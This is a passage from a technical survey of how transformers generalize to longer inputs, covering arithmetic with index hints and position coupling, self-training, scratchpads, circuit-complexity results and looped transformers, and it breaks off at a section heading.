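A column has only 200 possible cases (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry), and short sums cover them all. Finding the right column remains difficult. In a sum of two n-digit numbers, the two digits of a column are n + 1 tokens apart. If a model is trained on numbers of up to 10 digits, this distance is at most 11 during training, but it is 51 in a 50-digit sum.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, examined the errors that models trained on sums of up to 10 digits made on 11-digit sums. The models often added the digits next to the ones they should have added. Writing the matching digits side by side in the input didn't help, because the mistakes then moved to neighbouring places in the answer.

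### Index hints

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, who proposed the RASP-L conjecture, marked the columns with index hints, which are letters placed before the digits. The example becomes

a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = d2c0b7a0

with the answer written backwards. To fill in the digit after c, the model can look for the earlier c's and read the digits that follow them. This is the induction-head lookup that lets transformers copy long strings of distinct tokens. The starting letter is random, so training on short sums also covers the letters that long sums need.

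With hints and reversed answers, most runs added 50-digit numbers perfectly once the training sums had more than about 40 digits. The test used the hardest sums, in which a carry runs through every column, as in 381 + 619 = 1,000.

When answers were written in the usual order, models with hints failed on these sums until the researchers made long and short carry chains equally common in training. An incoming carry affects whether a column produces a carry only when the column's digits add up to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs. The chance of a carry travelling through ten such columns in a row is therefore about one in ten billion, so random training sums almost never include a chain that long.

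### One recipe, very different runs

Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined reversed digits and index hints with FIRE, a positional encoding that adds a learned function of

log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c · max(L, i) + 1)

to the attention score between positions i and j. The numbers c and L are also learned. The distance i − j can't exceed i, so the ratio stays between 0 and 1 at every length. The researchers also used random position numbers, as Ruoss and colleagues had done. This helped FIRE a lot but made another encoding, KerpleLog, much worse.

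The main model had 25 million parameters and trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. In the best of ten runs, it got over 98% of sums right at 100 digits, 2.5 times the longest training length, or roughly one mistake in 5,000 digits. With RoPE, KerpleLog or no encoding, even the best runs got visibly worse beyond 60 digits. Without index hints, every encoding failed to extrapolate, and the FIRE and NoPE models did poorly even on 40-digit sums.

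The length of sums that models could solve grew faster than the length they were trained on. Models trained on sums of up to 10 digits didn't extrapolate, but training on up to 20 digits let them reach 25, 30 let them reach 45, and 40 let them reach 100. Larger models weren't reliably better. A model with 5 million parameters got 80% of 100-digit sums right and outperformed one with 268 million.

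These are the best results from several runs that differed widely. Ten FIRE models with the same data order but different initial weights reached almost zero training loss and were perfect at the trained lengths, yet their accuracy on longer sums varied greatly. The researchers then trained 15 models from three sets of initial weights and five data orders. Results differed a lot between data orders even with the same initial weights, although some initial weights did well with nearly any order. According to McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, accuracy across the runs ranged from near-perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits.

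So the recipe makes 100-digit addition possible but doesn't make it likely in any one run. Changing the weight decay helped only slightly.

### Giving each column its own position

Index hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write them in its answer as well. Two groups working independently in 2024 put the same information into the positional encoding. McLeish and colleagues called their version Abacus embeddings, and Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, named theirs after the coupled position numbers. Both give all digits in a column the same position vector. With position coupling, the example looks like this:

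| | First number | Second number | Answer, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6 5 3 | 0 4 9 | 2 0 7 0 |
| Positions | 6 7 8 | 6 7 8 | 8 7 6 5 |

The first position number is random during training, so short sums also train the vectors for high positions.

Cho and colleagues proved that one layer with two attention heads can then add numbers of up to about 2^((d−17)/2) digits, where d is the number of entries in each token's vector. With 57 entries, that is about a million digits. A trained one-layer model worked much like the method above. One head attended to the two digits in the current column, and the other to the three tokens that determine the carry.

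The table compares the methods on sums of two numbers.

| Method | Digits in training | Digits in test | Exact-match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints | over 40 | 50 | Perfect in most runs |
| Index hints with FIRE | up to 40 | 100 | Over 98%, best of ten runs |
| Abacus embeddings | up to 20 | up to 100 | 93%, mean of three runs |
| Position coupling | up to 30 | 200 | Over 95%, median of eight runs |

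The Abacus figure is an average over many lengths beyond 20 digits. It rose to 99% when McLeish and colleagues also fed the input into every layer and reused layers. The position coupling result slightly overstates the method's performance, because Cho and colleagues picked the saved version of each model that had the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. Its advantage over index hints is still large, since models with hints in the same study didn't get past 50 digits and failed completely at 70.

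Both encodings also make success more consistent across runs, which suggests that finding the column was the unreliable step. But they help only with the kind of length they encode. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. Abacus scored 69% and FIRE 55% when the numbers were extended to 30 digits, but Abacus scored only 10% and FIRE 21% when the lists were extended to 30 numbers instead.

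Adding many numbers needs a second set of positions. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) gave each digit one position for its column and another for the number it belongs to. The model also wrote a running total after each addition, so each step added two numbers. After training on up to ten numbers of up to ten digits, the median model got at least 90% of sums right with up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. Models that wrote the same running totals but used FIRE position encoding, or no position encoding, failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

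### Borrowing length from a related task

The training mix can extend the range without marking the columns. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small RoPE models on a target task with short inputs and, at the same time, on related tasks with inputs twice as long.

| Target task | Target length | Related task | Related length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 | Adding columns without carries; marking the carries | 32 |
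| Addition | 16 | Subtraction | 32 |
| Addition | 8 | Multiplication with written steps | 16 |
| Copying a string | 16 | Finding what followed earlier characters | 32 |
| Reversing a string and switching its case | 16 | Reversing; switching case | 32 |
| Tracing a search through a maze | 32 | Finding the shortest path through a maze | 64 |

The figures are the maximum training lengths, in digits, characters or maze points. All arithmetic tasks used reversed digits. Models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits. In the best runs that also trained on a related task, addition worked up to about that task's maximum training length.

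The range didn't grow when the second task was to copy the first number of a long sum, even though the input looks just like addition, so seeing longer inputs was not enough. Reversing strings didn't help with copying them either. Across training lengths from 4 to 256, transfer was strongest when neither task's training length was more than about twice the other's.

The result in the first row of the table is less surprising than it looks, because the model had already learned both halves of the solution at 32 digits from the related tasks and only had to combine them. For 653 + 49, adding the columns without carries gives 2 9 6 from right to left, and the incoming carries are 0 1 1. Adding these digit by digit, and dropping any new carry, gives 2 0 7, which is the reversed answer. Transfer from subtraction is stronger evidence, because subtraction answers don't contain the answer to the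 sum.

Transfer was also unstable. Cai and colleagues trained five models on each combination, changing only the initial weights, and only some extrapolated. Within a single run, accuracy on 17 to 32 digits rose and fell throughout training, while accuracy up to 16 digits stayed high. Past 32 digits, where neither task had training examples, accuracy remained low.

To test whether the tasks used the same attention heads, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its average and measured how much accuracy dropped on each task. This gave a map of which of the model's 36 heads each task relied on. At points in training where the maps for addition and subtraction were more alike, addition also came closer to subtraction's range. Addition and the copying task showed no such link. For the string tasks, similarity between the maps tracked transfer, but similarity between the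 attention patterns did not. The evidence fits the idea that addition reuses heads trained on longer subtraction problems, but it is only correlational, because the experiment didn't force the tasks to share heads and then measure the effect.

### Training on the model's own answers

A model can also produce its own longer training examples. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a NoPE model with 14 million parameters on two million correct reversed sums of up to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 sums of 17 digits and trained on its own answers together with the original data. The next round used 18-digit sums, and so on. The model eventually got nearly all 100-digit sums right, although it was never given correct answers to sums longer than 16 digits.

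Training a model on its own answers works only if it is already accurate on slightly longer sums, because wrong answers become training data for the next round. Lee and colleagues call the resulting collapse an error avalanche. It happened within a few rounds when the answers were in the usual order and the model started from 10 digits.

Many of the wrong answers were too short because the model had dropped digits, so the researchers threw out every answer clearly shorter than the longest one in its batch. After 60 rounds of training with this filter, the model was over 98% accurate up to 70 digits and still did well at 75. The filter works without checking whether answers are right, but its designer has to know that sums of equally long numbers have about the same length.

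For multiplication with written steps, the researchers also trained five models from different seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, individual models averaged 31% accuracy, while the answers that passed the vote were 93% accurate. Combining the vote with the length filter extended near-perfect multiplication from five-digit to nine-digit numbers in 31 rounds.

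The model can tolerate some wrong answers in its training data. When the researchers deliberately added them, it tolerated more after 20 rounds than after five. Dropped digits and near misses did more harm than random numbers, probably because they form a pattern that the model can learn. However, the model's accuracy on sums it had once answered wrongly fell as training went on.

The model also extrapolated further beyond its training lengths after each round, so later rounds could add several lengths at once. This faster schedule used accuracy on the test sums to choose the next lengths, so it only works where the right answers are known. Self-training needs a supply of longer problems and a way to rank their difficulty. It couldn't start when the model multiplied without written steps, because the model solved none of the longer problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning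 with Length Generalization* (2025) reports that self-training can also lengthen written chains of reasoning.

### Extrapolation, or an answer supplied by design?

Philip Lee (2025), in *Position as Probability*, calls digit-aligned encodings "hand-crafted supervision" and argues that they fail when the pattern of markers changes. The objection also applies to self-training, where the length filter builds in knowledge about the right answers. Lee instead uses a learned position marker that can move forward or back, stay in place, or return to the start. With written steps and no hints, it extended addition from 10 digits to over 30. But a marker that moves one place at a time is already well suited to arithmetic, and Lee turned on one of its functions only for some tasks.

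Cho and colleagues partly agree with the criticism. They describe position coupling as a way to build in structure the designer already knows, and they leave open how to find such structure in ordinary language. Golowich, Jelassi and Brandfonbrener (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, partly address this by training a model to predict the shared position numbers itself. The model no longer needs them in the test input, but the training data must still include the correct ones.

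In defence of these methods, neither the hints nor the shared positions reveal the answer to any sum. The model still has to learn to add a column and carry, then do so correctly hundreds of times in a row. McLeish and colleagues point out that people also line up the columns before adding long numbers by hand.

The aligned models extrapolate in length, since they add numbers longer than any in their training data. But the designer has already marked which digits belong together, which is the part of the problem that changes with length, so the model only has to learn the part that stays the same. Success with aligned digits is therefore weak evidence about tasks where nobody has marked which parts of the input belong together. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still describes ordinary transformers as struggling to extrapolate on binary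 addition without hints.

Supplying more of the procedure can extend the range much further. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained controllers, which choose the next step of a procedure, on records of every step in adding binary numbers of at most three digits. Some controllers then added 5,000-digit numbers, which took about 50 million steps.

The other two methods extrapolate in a weaker sense. Cai and colleagues' models added longer numbers than they had been trained to add, but the inputs were never much longer than the longest of any kind in their training data. Lee and colleagues' final model had already trained on sums about as long as those it solved. The model extrapolated only a short distance in each round, and the achievement was to repeat this over many rounds without being given correct answers.

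Ordinary text may contain useful related tasks that nobody designed. Cai and colleagues further trained saved versions of the 360-million-parameter SmolLM, taken from different points in its training on text and code, on short reversed sums. The model could solve almost none of these sums before the extra training. Afterwards, the versions saved later did better on sums longer than those they had practised.

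## Do scratchpads let a model handle longer problems?

A transformer can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps in one pass through its layers, but it can continue the work by writing down its results and reading them in later passes. The written steps are called a scratchpad, or chain of thought.

Parity is a simple example. For each bit of a string, the model writes whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0):

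| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scratchpad | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last entry is the answer, so this string has an even number of 1s. Each entry depends on only two tokens, the entry before it and one bit of the input. These tokens have only four possible combinations, and short strings contain them all. A model that has learned this step could in principle repeat it on a string of any length.

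The scratchpad removes the problem of depth but makes the text longer, and the model has to find the right bit at every step. In a string of n bits, the bit for the next entry is always n tokens back. A model trained on strings of up to 20 bits has never had to look back 21 tokens for it. It can't recognise the bit by its content either, because the input contains only 0s and 1s.

### Early results with fine-tuning and prompting

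Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced scratchpads in *Show Your Work*, where they trained transformers to write out their steps on tasks ranging from long addition to running computer programs. This greatly improved results, but mainly on problems like those in training. The gains were modest on longer sums, according to Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*.

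Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models from LaMDA, a family of Google language models, to give the parity of strings of 10 to 21 bits without a scratchpad. (Fine-tuning means training a model further on one task.) Models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters all failed in much the same way on longer strings. Models fine-tuned to write the running parity in a scratchpad also lost accuracy quickly past the training lengths.

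The errors suggest that the models were attending to the wrong tokens. On strings longer than those in training, they made mistakes even in the first few entries, although they had been trained on those steps many times. The researchers then padded all the inputs to the same number of tokens and kept the next bit the same distance back each time. This helped, but large errors remained, and the researchers concluded that irrelevant tokens were the main cause.

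Prompting worked better. The largest LaMDA model, with 128 billion parameters, received a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training. The task was parity in the form of a story about people who do or don't flip a coin. The model saw examples with about four flips and could then follow stories with up to 20, with accuracy well above chance. It did much worse at tracking the values of variables in short programs.

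The coin stories also made lookup easier, so this comparison doesn't show that prompting itself made the difference. Every flip had a number and a person's name, and both appeared again in the matching line of the scratchpad. These labels, which the plain strings of 0s and 1s lacked, could work like the index hints that help models line up digits in addition. But the format is probably not the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on the coin stories improved accuracy overall while reducing it on the longest ones. The decline disappeared when each prompt in the fine-tuning data also included worked examples.

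### Hiding all but the last step

A scratchpad can make a task learnable by lowering what Abbe and colleagues call its globality degree, the smallest number of tokens that together give any useful information about the answer. When the task is to compute the parity of half the bits in a string, and the model has to discover which half, the degree grows with the length of the string. If the scratchpad keeps a running parity, the degree is only 2 for each step. When the task is to tell whether two points are on the same ring, the degree drops to 3 if the model writes down the path from one of the points.

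The training data must show the model what to write, though. Abbe and colleagues proved, for a variant of the ring task and under certain technical assumptions, that room to write intermediate tokens doesn't help a model trained without examples of useful steps.

Even with good examples, the model may learn the number of steps along with the steps themselves. In one experiment, every input listed the connections between 24 points. Paths took 6 steps in training and 12 in testing, so only the depth of the problem changed. The model soon became perfect on 6-step paths but failed on 12-step ones.

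To prevent this, the researchers designed an inductive scratchpad. When the model writes a new step, an attention mask hides every earlier step except the last one, and the positions are renumbered to match. This leaves only the question and the previous step visible, so the input for the twelfth step has the same form as the input for the second. With this change, a model trained on paths of 6 steps could follow paths of 12.

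The gain varied across tasks where the question itself gets longer. Models trained on parity with up to 30 bits reached 50 to 55 bits, depending on the seed. Addition extended from 10 digits to 18, or from 4 to 26 with a less natural input format. Hiding old steps doesn't shorten the question, so the model still has to find the right digit among more digits than in training. The method also requires each step to include everything the next step needs from earlier ones.

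### Copying the last line with small changes

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, took their format from the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any algorithm. It stores symbols on a tape and changes one of them at a time, so the tape after each step is a nearly exact copy of the tape before. A Turing Program writes out the whole tape at every step. For 4324 + 139, the model writes:

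1. 4324+139
2. 432e+13j (1,3)
3. 43c+1d (0,63)
4. 4d+b (0,463)
5. e+^ (0,4463)
6. 4463

Letters mark the digits to add next, with a for 0, b for 1 and so on. In the second line, e and j mean 4 and 9. Their sum is 13, so the brackets contain a carry of 1 and the first answer digit, 3. The next line drops the two used digits and moves on to the next column.

This takes about 15,000 tokens for the sum of two 100-digit numbers, and doubling the number of digits quadruples the length. Hou and colleagues let the model attend only to the latest 500 tokens, as in training, which is enough to cover the line it is writing and the line before. Like the inductive scratchpad, this hides old steps. It also keeps attention from spreading over more tokens than in training, so the method avoids dilution rather than overcoming it.

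To copy a line, the model can match the last few tokens it wrote to the same tokens in the previous line, then copy what comes next. Some attention heads attend only to the nearest one to six tokens, which helps with this matching, and the others attend to all tokens without positional information. The matching fails if the same run of tokens appears twice. In a random 100-digit number, the chance that any run of six digits repeats is only about 0.4%, but in a number like 111…1 every run repeats. The proof that transformers can execute Turing Programs therefore excludes inputs and computations with repeated runs of a chosen length.

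After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, a model with 150 million parameters got 98% of 100-digit sums right. It was also about 97% accurate at multiplying 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers. Performance on long inputs varied considerably between seeds. Hou and colleagues also trained models to imitate randomly generated Turing machines, and these worked almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. But each test covered only one step of the machine, so the results don't show how quickly errors would build up over many steps.

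### Why some chains extend further than others

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* reports that the operation at each step also matters. The paper studies chains of instructions such as "x₁ is x₀ plus 2" and "x₂ is x₁ plus 5", where the model has to write down each variable's value in turn. To do this, it must find the current value and the next instruction at each step. Every variable has its own name, so the model can find both by matching names. When the researchers changed the order of the instructions, the model still attended to the right ones.

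The paper compares two kinds of instruction. The first rotates a pointer on a dial with six positions. For any two positions, exactly one of the six rotations leads from the first to the second. The second kind shuffles objects among five places, and the model tracks one of them. Of the 120 possible shuffles, 24 move an object from the first place to the third, for example. A model that attends to the wrong shuffle still gets the right answer if that shuffle moves the object to the same place. Training on shuffles therefore does less to make attention precise, and imprecise attention does more harm as the number of irrelevant instructions grows.

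The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer without positional encoding. With rotations, training on chains of one and two steps is enough to solve chains whose length grows as a power of the vocabulary size. With shuffles, the guarantee covers only chains twice as long as those in training, although the theorem doesn't rule out success on longer ones. In experiments, models trained on chains of 5 steps were nearly perfect at 160 steps with rotations but failed on much shorter chains with shuffles.

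I doubt that misleading instructions explain the whole gap in these experiments, because they were almost equally common in both tasks. A random shuffle has the right effect one time in five, and a random rotation has it one time in six, since the same rotation can occur more than once in a chain. The shuffle task also had 120 different instructions to learn, compared with 6 in the rotation task, which may have contributed to the gap.

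Self-training, which had also worked for longer addition problems, let the model solve longer shuffles. The model trained on 5-step shuffles wrote solutions to 10-step problems, and the researchers trained it on those solutions. After they repeated this with 20 and then 40 steps, the model was nearly perfect on problems of up to 160 steps. They also proved that each round can double the length until the model runs out of variable names.

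### Turing-completeness and its conditions

Researchers study what written steps add in theory by comparing transformers with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length and a circuit size that grows at most polynomially with that length. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and majority over any number of inputs. Parity, multiplication and sorting are all in TC⁰, but tracking an object through a long series of shuffles among five positions probably isn't. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass.

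With enough written steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. Earlier proofs of this show that suitable parameters exist, but not that a model trained on short chains would learn to continue long ones.

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, included extrapolation in the requirement. They used C-RASP, the language of programs that count symbols and compare the totals, and let its programs write tokens. The idealised learner from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* then extrapolates on every task that has such a program. Parity has no C-RASP program without written steps, but it has a short one with them. An equivalent version is:

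1. If #1 − 2 · #M > 0, write the mark M.
2. If #1 − 2 · #M = 0, answer "even".
3. If #1 − 2 · #M < 0, answer "odd".

For five 1s, the model writes M three times, which brings the difference to −1, so the answer is "odd". Unlike the running-parity scratchpad, this one never requires the model to find a particular bit.

The same idea can simulate a counter machine, which stores a few numbers and can only add to them, subtract from them and check whether they are zero. A counter machine can still compute anything that a Turing machine can. Jiang and colleagues used this simulation to prove Turing-completeness for all problems in which only the number of each symbol matters. Counting isn't enough when the order of the symbols matters, so no such program can, for example, recognise palindromes of every length.

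Jiang and colleagues removed this restriction with a special positional encoding, in which the binary digits of a token's position determine which earlier tokens it singles out. Before it computes, the model writes filler until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes the input. An input of 20 symbols needs over two million tokens of filler, so the proof shows what is possible but doesn't offer a practical method.

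The experiments trained models on lengths up to 100 in five tasks, such as recognising prime numbers and checking multiplication. When numbers were written as rows of identical letters, accuracy stayed above 99% up to length 300. For binary numbers, accuracy was 100% with the special encoding, but without it, accuracy was at most 0.4% beyond length 100.

### A barrier at TC⁰

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, by Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (April 2026), seems to contradict this. It proves that C-RASP programs with written steps can decide only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes a fixed vocabulary and covers models with absolute positions or no positional encoding, and the researchers expect the same limit for RoPE and ALiBi. Under these conditions, written steps can help with parity, which is in TC⁰, but the theory guarantees nothing for problems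 outside it.

The two results are compatible. Part of Jiang and colleagues' proof uses a fixed vocabulary and no special encoding, but it covers only problems whose answer depends solely on how many times each symbol appears. These problems are all in TC⁰, however hard they are to compute, because TC⁰ allows a separate circuit for each length. A string of 1,000 a's and b's has only 1,001 possible numbers of a's, so the circuit for that length can store all the answers. For problems that depend on order, Jiang and colleagues need the special positional encoding, which Kraus and colleagues' barrier does not cover.

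Kraus and colleagues get past the barrier by giving every input position its own extra token, called a signpost, so the vocabulary grows with the input. The model refers to a position by writing its signpost, and can later find that position by matching the token. As with index hints for addition, the numbering starts at a random point during training, so short examples also cover the signposts that long inputs need.

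Signposts alone don't show the model which entry for a position is the latest. Suppose position 7 starts at 0, changes to 1, back to 0 and to 1 again. If the scratchpad lists only the new values, the model has to find the last entry for position 7, and C-RASP has no way to do that at arbitrary distances. If the scratchpad lists the changes instead (0→1, 1→0, 0→1), the model can count two increases and one decrease, so the current value is 1. With signposts and logged changes, the idealised learner can extrapolate on any computable problem, and the scratchpad is only a constant factor longer than the computation it records.

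All these methods make it possible to find the right information in a growing text, but each requires something different:

| Method | What makes lookup work | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|
| Turing Programs | No run of tokens repeats | Most Turing machines, for a limited number of steps |
| Chains of named variables | Every step has a new name | Rotations and shuffles |
| Counter machine | Only counts matter | Any computation on counts |
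| Counter machine with special encoding | Position numbers spell out the input | Any computation |
| Signposts and logged changes | Every position has its own token | Any computation |

The barrier also has limited bearing on practice, because it shows only that an idealised learner must fail at some greater length, which could be far more than twice the training length. Real models also have a limited context window, so they need only a finite number of signposts.

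In experiments with 25-million-parameter models, the scratchpad format clearly affected how well they handled longer inputs. For parity, the improved scratchpad alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has one more word than there are 1s in the input, and the last word is the answer. Models trained with this format on strings of up to 30 bits worked reliably at 60 bits, while models with a standard scratchpad failed. On five-place shuffles, signposts extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and logged changes improved the results further. These figures come from the best three seeds for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so typical runs probably did worse.

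The same ideas helped three open language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that had no special training. Numbered markers in the worked examples improved their accuracy on shuffles and logical formulas, especially longer ones. The models also gave the final value of a variable in code more accurately when comments listed each change, such as "1 -> 0". But the comments also repeated the new value, which may have helped by itself.

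### Training a model to drop its written steps

Written steps make answers slower and more expensive, so some researchers train models to do without them. They first teach the model to write every step, then remove the steps from the training data one at a time until the model gives only the answer. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, tested this on tasks such as adding between 15 and 25 numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by n (addition modulo n).

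Models trained from the start to give only the answer failed. Models that had first learned to write the steps could often answer correctly without writing them, even though they had only four layers. Wider models succeeded more often than deeper ones with the same number of parameters. This suggests that the models had found a method that does much of the computation in parallel, rather than carrying out the written steps in successive layers.

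Models that had learned to skip the steps often failed on sequences whose numbers had an unusually high or low total, even when they were perfect on ordinary sequences. Models that wrote out their steps did about equally well on both kinds. In two runs that the paper follows in detail, accuracy on the unusual sequences declined as the researchers removed more steps.

The unusual sequences were no longer than those in training, so they don't test length extrapolation, but the models would probably have trouble with longer sequences too. When a model adds 25 random numbers from 0 to 2, the total is between 13 and 37 more than 99% of the time. A model could learn the right remainder for each of these totals without learning a rule that works for others. With 100 numbers, the average total is 100, far above the totals it saw in training. A model that writes down the remainder after each number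 never has to handle a large total.

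## Can a transformer reason more steps deep than it was trained to?

A transformer that doesn't write out intermediate steps has to fit all its reasoning steps into its layers. Some models can still reason more steps deep than they did in training if they run the same layers more times.

### Why each hop may need its own copy of the facts

To name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, a model needs the fact about John Lennon's spouse stored in its later layers. A copy in the early layers is enough to answer a direct question about Lennon's spouse, so a later copy helps during training only if the fact also appears as the second link of a chain. Longer chains need copies in even later layers, so a model trained on chains of five facts may have nothing stored in the layers where a sixth lookup would take place.

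Kohli and colleagues tested this with 40,000 invented facts. They trained models on each fact individually and on 273,600 chains of two facts, but kept 5% of the facts out of the chains. An eight-layer model never learned to combine the held-out facts, however long it trained. It found the entity in the middle of the chain but couldn't retrieve the second fact. A four-layer model that ran its layers twice did learn to combine them. It does as much computation as the eight-layer model, but its second run can look up any fact that its first run could.

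*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports a much weaker result for a similar model, which scored 71.1% on in-distribution two-link chains and only 8.3% out of distribution. One possible cause is that the model's vector for the middle entity differs from that entity's input vector. Shorter training may also have contributed, since this model made 3,000 passes through its data, while Kohli and colleagues' two-loop model needed about 7,000.

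### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly. In a common design, the internal vectors start at zero and change as follows:

h₀ = 0, hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ + e)

Here e is the vectors of the input tokens, and F is the block, which has the same parameters in every loop. After the last loop, an output layer turns the vectors into an answer. Adding e in every loop, called re-injection, keeps the question available however much the earlier loops have changed the vectors. Kohli and colleagues' simpler design starts from h₀ = e and computes hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ). A four-layer block that runs eight times is as deep as 32 ordinary layers.

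During training, the number of loops can be fixed, random or matched to each problem. At test time, the model needs a rule for when to stop. If we know how many steps the problem takes, we can set the number of loops in advance. Otherwise, the model can run many loops and keep its most confident answer, or stop when its output probabilities barely change. Kohli and colleagues found that this last rule often stopped the model too early, because the probabilities could settle while still spread across several answers. They got better results by also requiring a confident answer.

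In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) matched the number of loops to the input length. Parity has no known RASP-L program that works in one pass, but a short program can update the result for one bit, and running it n times handles n bits. The training data contained no intermediate results, but the model had to give the right answer after 12 loops for 12 bits and 13 loops for 13 bits, which favours a block that does one reusable step.

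After training on strings of up to 20 bits, the model was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 bits. It also copied strings and added binary numbers almost perfectly when they were ten digits longer than in training, where ordinary transformers failed. These results depended on knowing the right number of loops. Stopping at the loop where the model was most confident worked almost as well on tasks where the answer stopped changing with more loops, but worse on the others.

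### Following longer chains of facts

Kohli and colleagues' second experiment didn't match the loops to the problem. They trained four-layer blocks on 2,000 facts and added longer chains one link at a time, whenever the model reached 95% on held-out chains of the current length. With the number of loops used in training, all the models struggled on longer chains. With more loops, some went further:

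| Loops in training | Longest training chain | Longest chain followed with extra loops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 14 |
| 6 | 13 | 17 |
| 8 | 12 | 19 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Random, 2 to 8 | 12 | 19 |

Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra ones. Among models trained on chains of the same length, the maximum number of training loops seemed to determine how many steps deep a model could reason. Training with random loop counts also let models learn longer chains.

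The course of training suggests that these models learned a reusable step. The model with random loop counts needed over 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four links, but very few more to learn chains of up to 19 links.

### Three tasks and a harmful kind of supervision

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tested small looped transformers on three yes-or-no tasks, where guessing gives about 50%.

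| Task | Training depth | Loops in training | Accuracy on deeper problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a path between two points in a network? | 1–5 links | 5–8 | 100% at 8 links, chance at 10 |
| Is a nested logical expression true? | 1–8 levels | 4–16 | Over 90% at 14 levels |
| Does a family relation follow from shuffled sentences? | 2–5 links | 1–12 | At least 66% at 6 and 7 links, near chance at 9 |

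In the network task, a mask let attention connect only neighbouring points, so information moved one link per loop. The model needed at least as many loops as links, and with one loop fewer it performed at chance. This mask builds part of the solution into the model, but an ordinary transformer still reached only 77% at 6 links and fell to chance at 8. On the other two tasks, ordinary transformers with four to six times the parameters did slightly better than the looped ones, so looping saved parameters there but didn't extend the range.

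A model with a learned stopping rule did badly on the network task, and its accuracy fell to chance at 8 or more links. The model was penalized for every extra loop, and its average loop count rose only from about 3 for one link to 4.5 for 8 to 12 links.

Chen also compared two ways of training a wider version of the network model. When the loss depended only on the answer after the last loop, the model got 84% of 10-link problems right. When the loss also covered the answer after each earlier loop, accuracy fell to about 50%, even when the earlier answers had only a tenth of the weight.

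The likely reason is that the added loss penalised the model for not producing the final answer before it had run enough loops to compute it. No information can travel 12 links in one loop, but the models trained this way got 65% to 69% of 12-link problems right after one loop. They had probably learned to use clues such as how many connections the network has, which don't help on deeper problems. The target after every loop was the final answer, whereas a scratchpad teaches a model the correct intermediate steps.

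### Loops and steps are not the same

A loop doesn't have to correspond to one step of the problem. Kohli and colleagues' model learned chains of 16 links with 8 loops, or two links per loop. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, therefore counted steps and loops separately when they compared this design with that of Fan and colleagues. They trained both designs on chains of up to 11 links.

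The two designs learned different methods. In Fan and colleagues' design, the position that will give the answer stores the current entity. In each loop, that position attends to the next relation, and the next entity replaces the current one. In Kohli and colleagues' design, the entity reached after each link appears at the position of that link's relation, and each loop extends this by one or two positions. Both patterns continued past the training length. When Liang and colleagues swapped an early entity for another in 14-link chains, the second model's answer changed in 73% of cases to the one that the new entity implied.

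On much longer chains, both methods broke down. In the first design, the vector at the answer position deteriorated. On inputs of 30 tokens, the model found the next entity only 5.5% of the time over a range of links beyond the training length. Inserting the matching vector from a 20-token version of the same chain raised this to 84%.

In the second design, a vector could hold the right entity in a form the block could no longer use. After extra loops, the researchers could still read one early entity from its vector 97% of the time, but the model's score for the next link fell from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a fixed correction to the vector raised the score to 0.70. Neither design reliably repaired its own mistakes.

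Correct answers on long problems don't prove that a model carried out every step, either. In one task, the model repeatedly multiplies a number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by M. If M is 50 and the last two inputs are 10 and 5, the result is always 6, because

5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6

for any earlier number s. A model can therefore often ignore most of a long problem. If M is prime, multiplying by a nonzero remainder never loses information in this way. Fan and colleagues' design extrapolated for all five composite values of M that Liang and colleagues tried, but for only one of three primes. With M = 50, the correct intermediate numbers became clearly readable only near the end. The chains of facts in both studies were built to rule out this shortcut.

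### When extra loops spoil the answer

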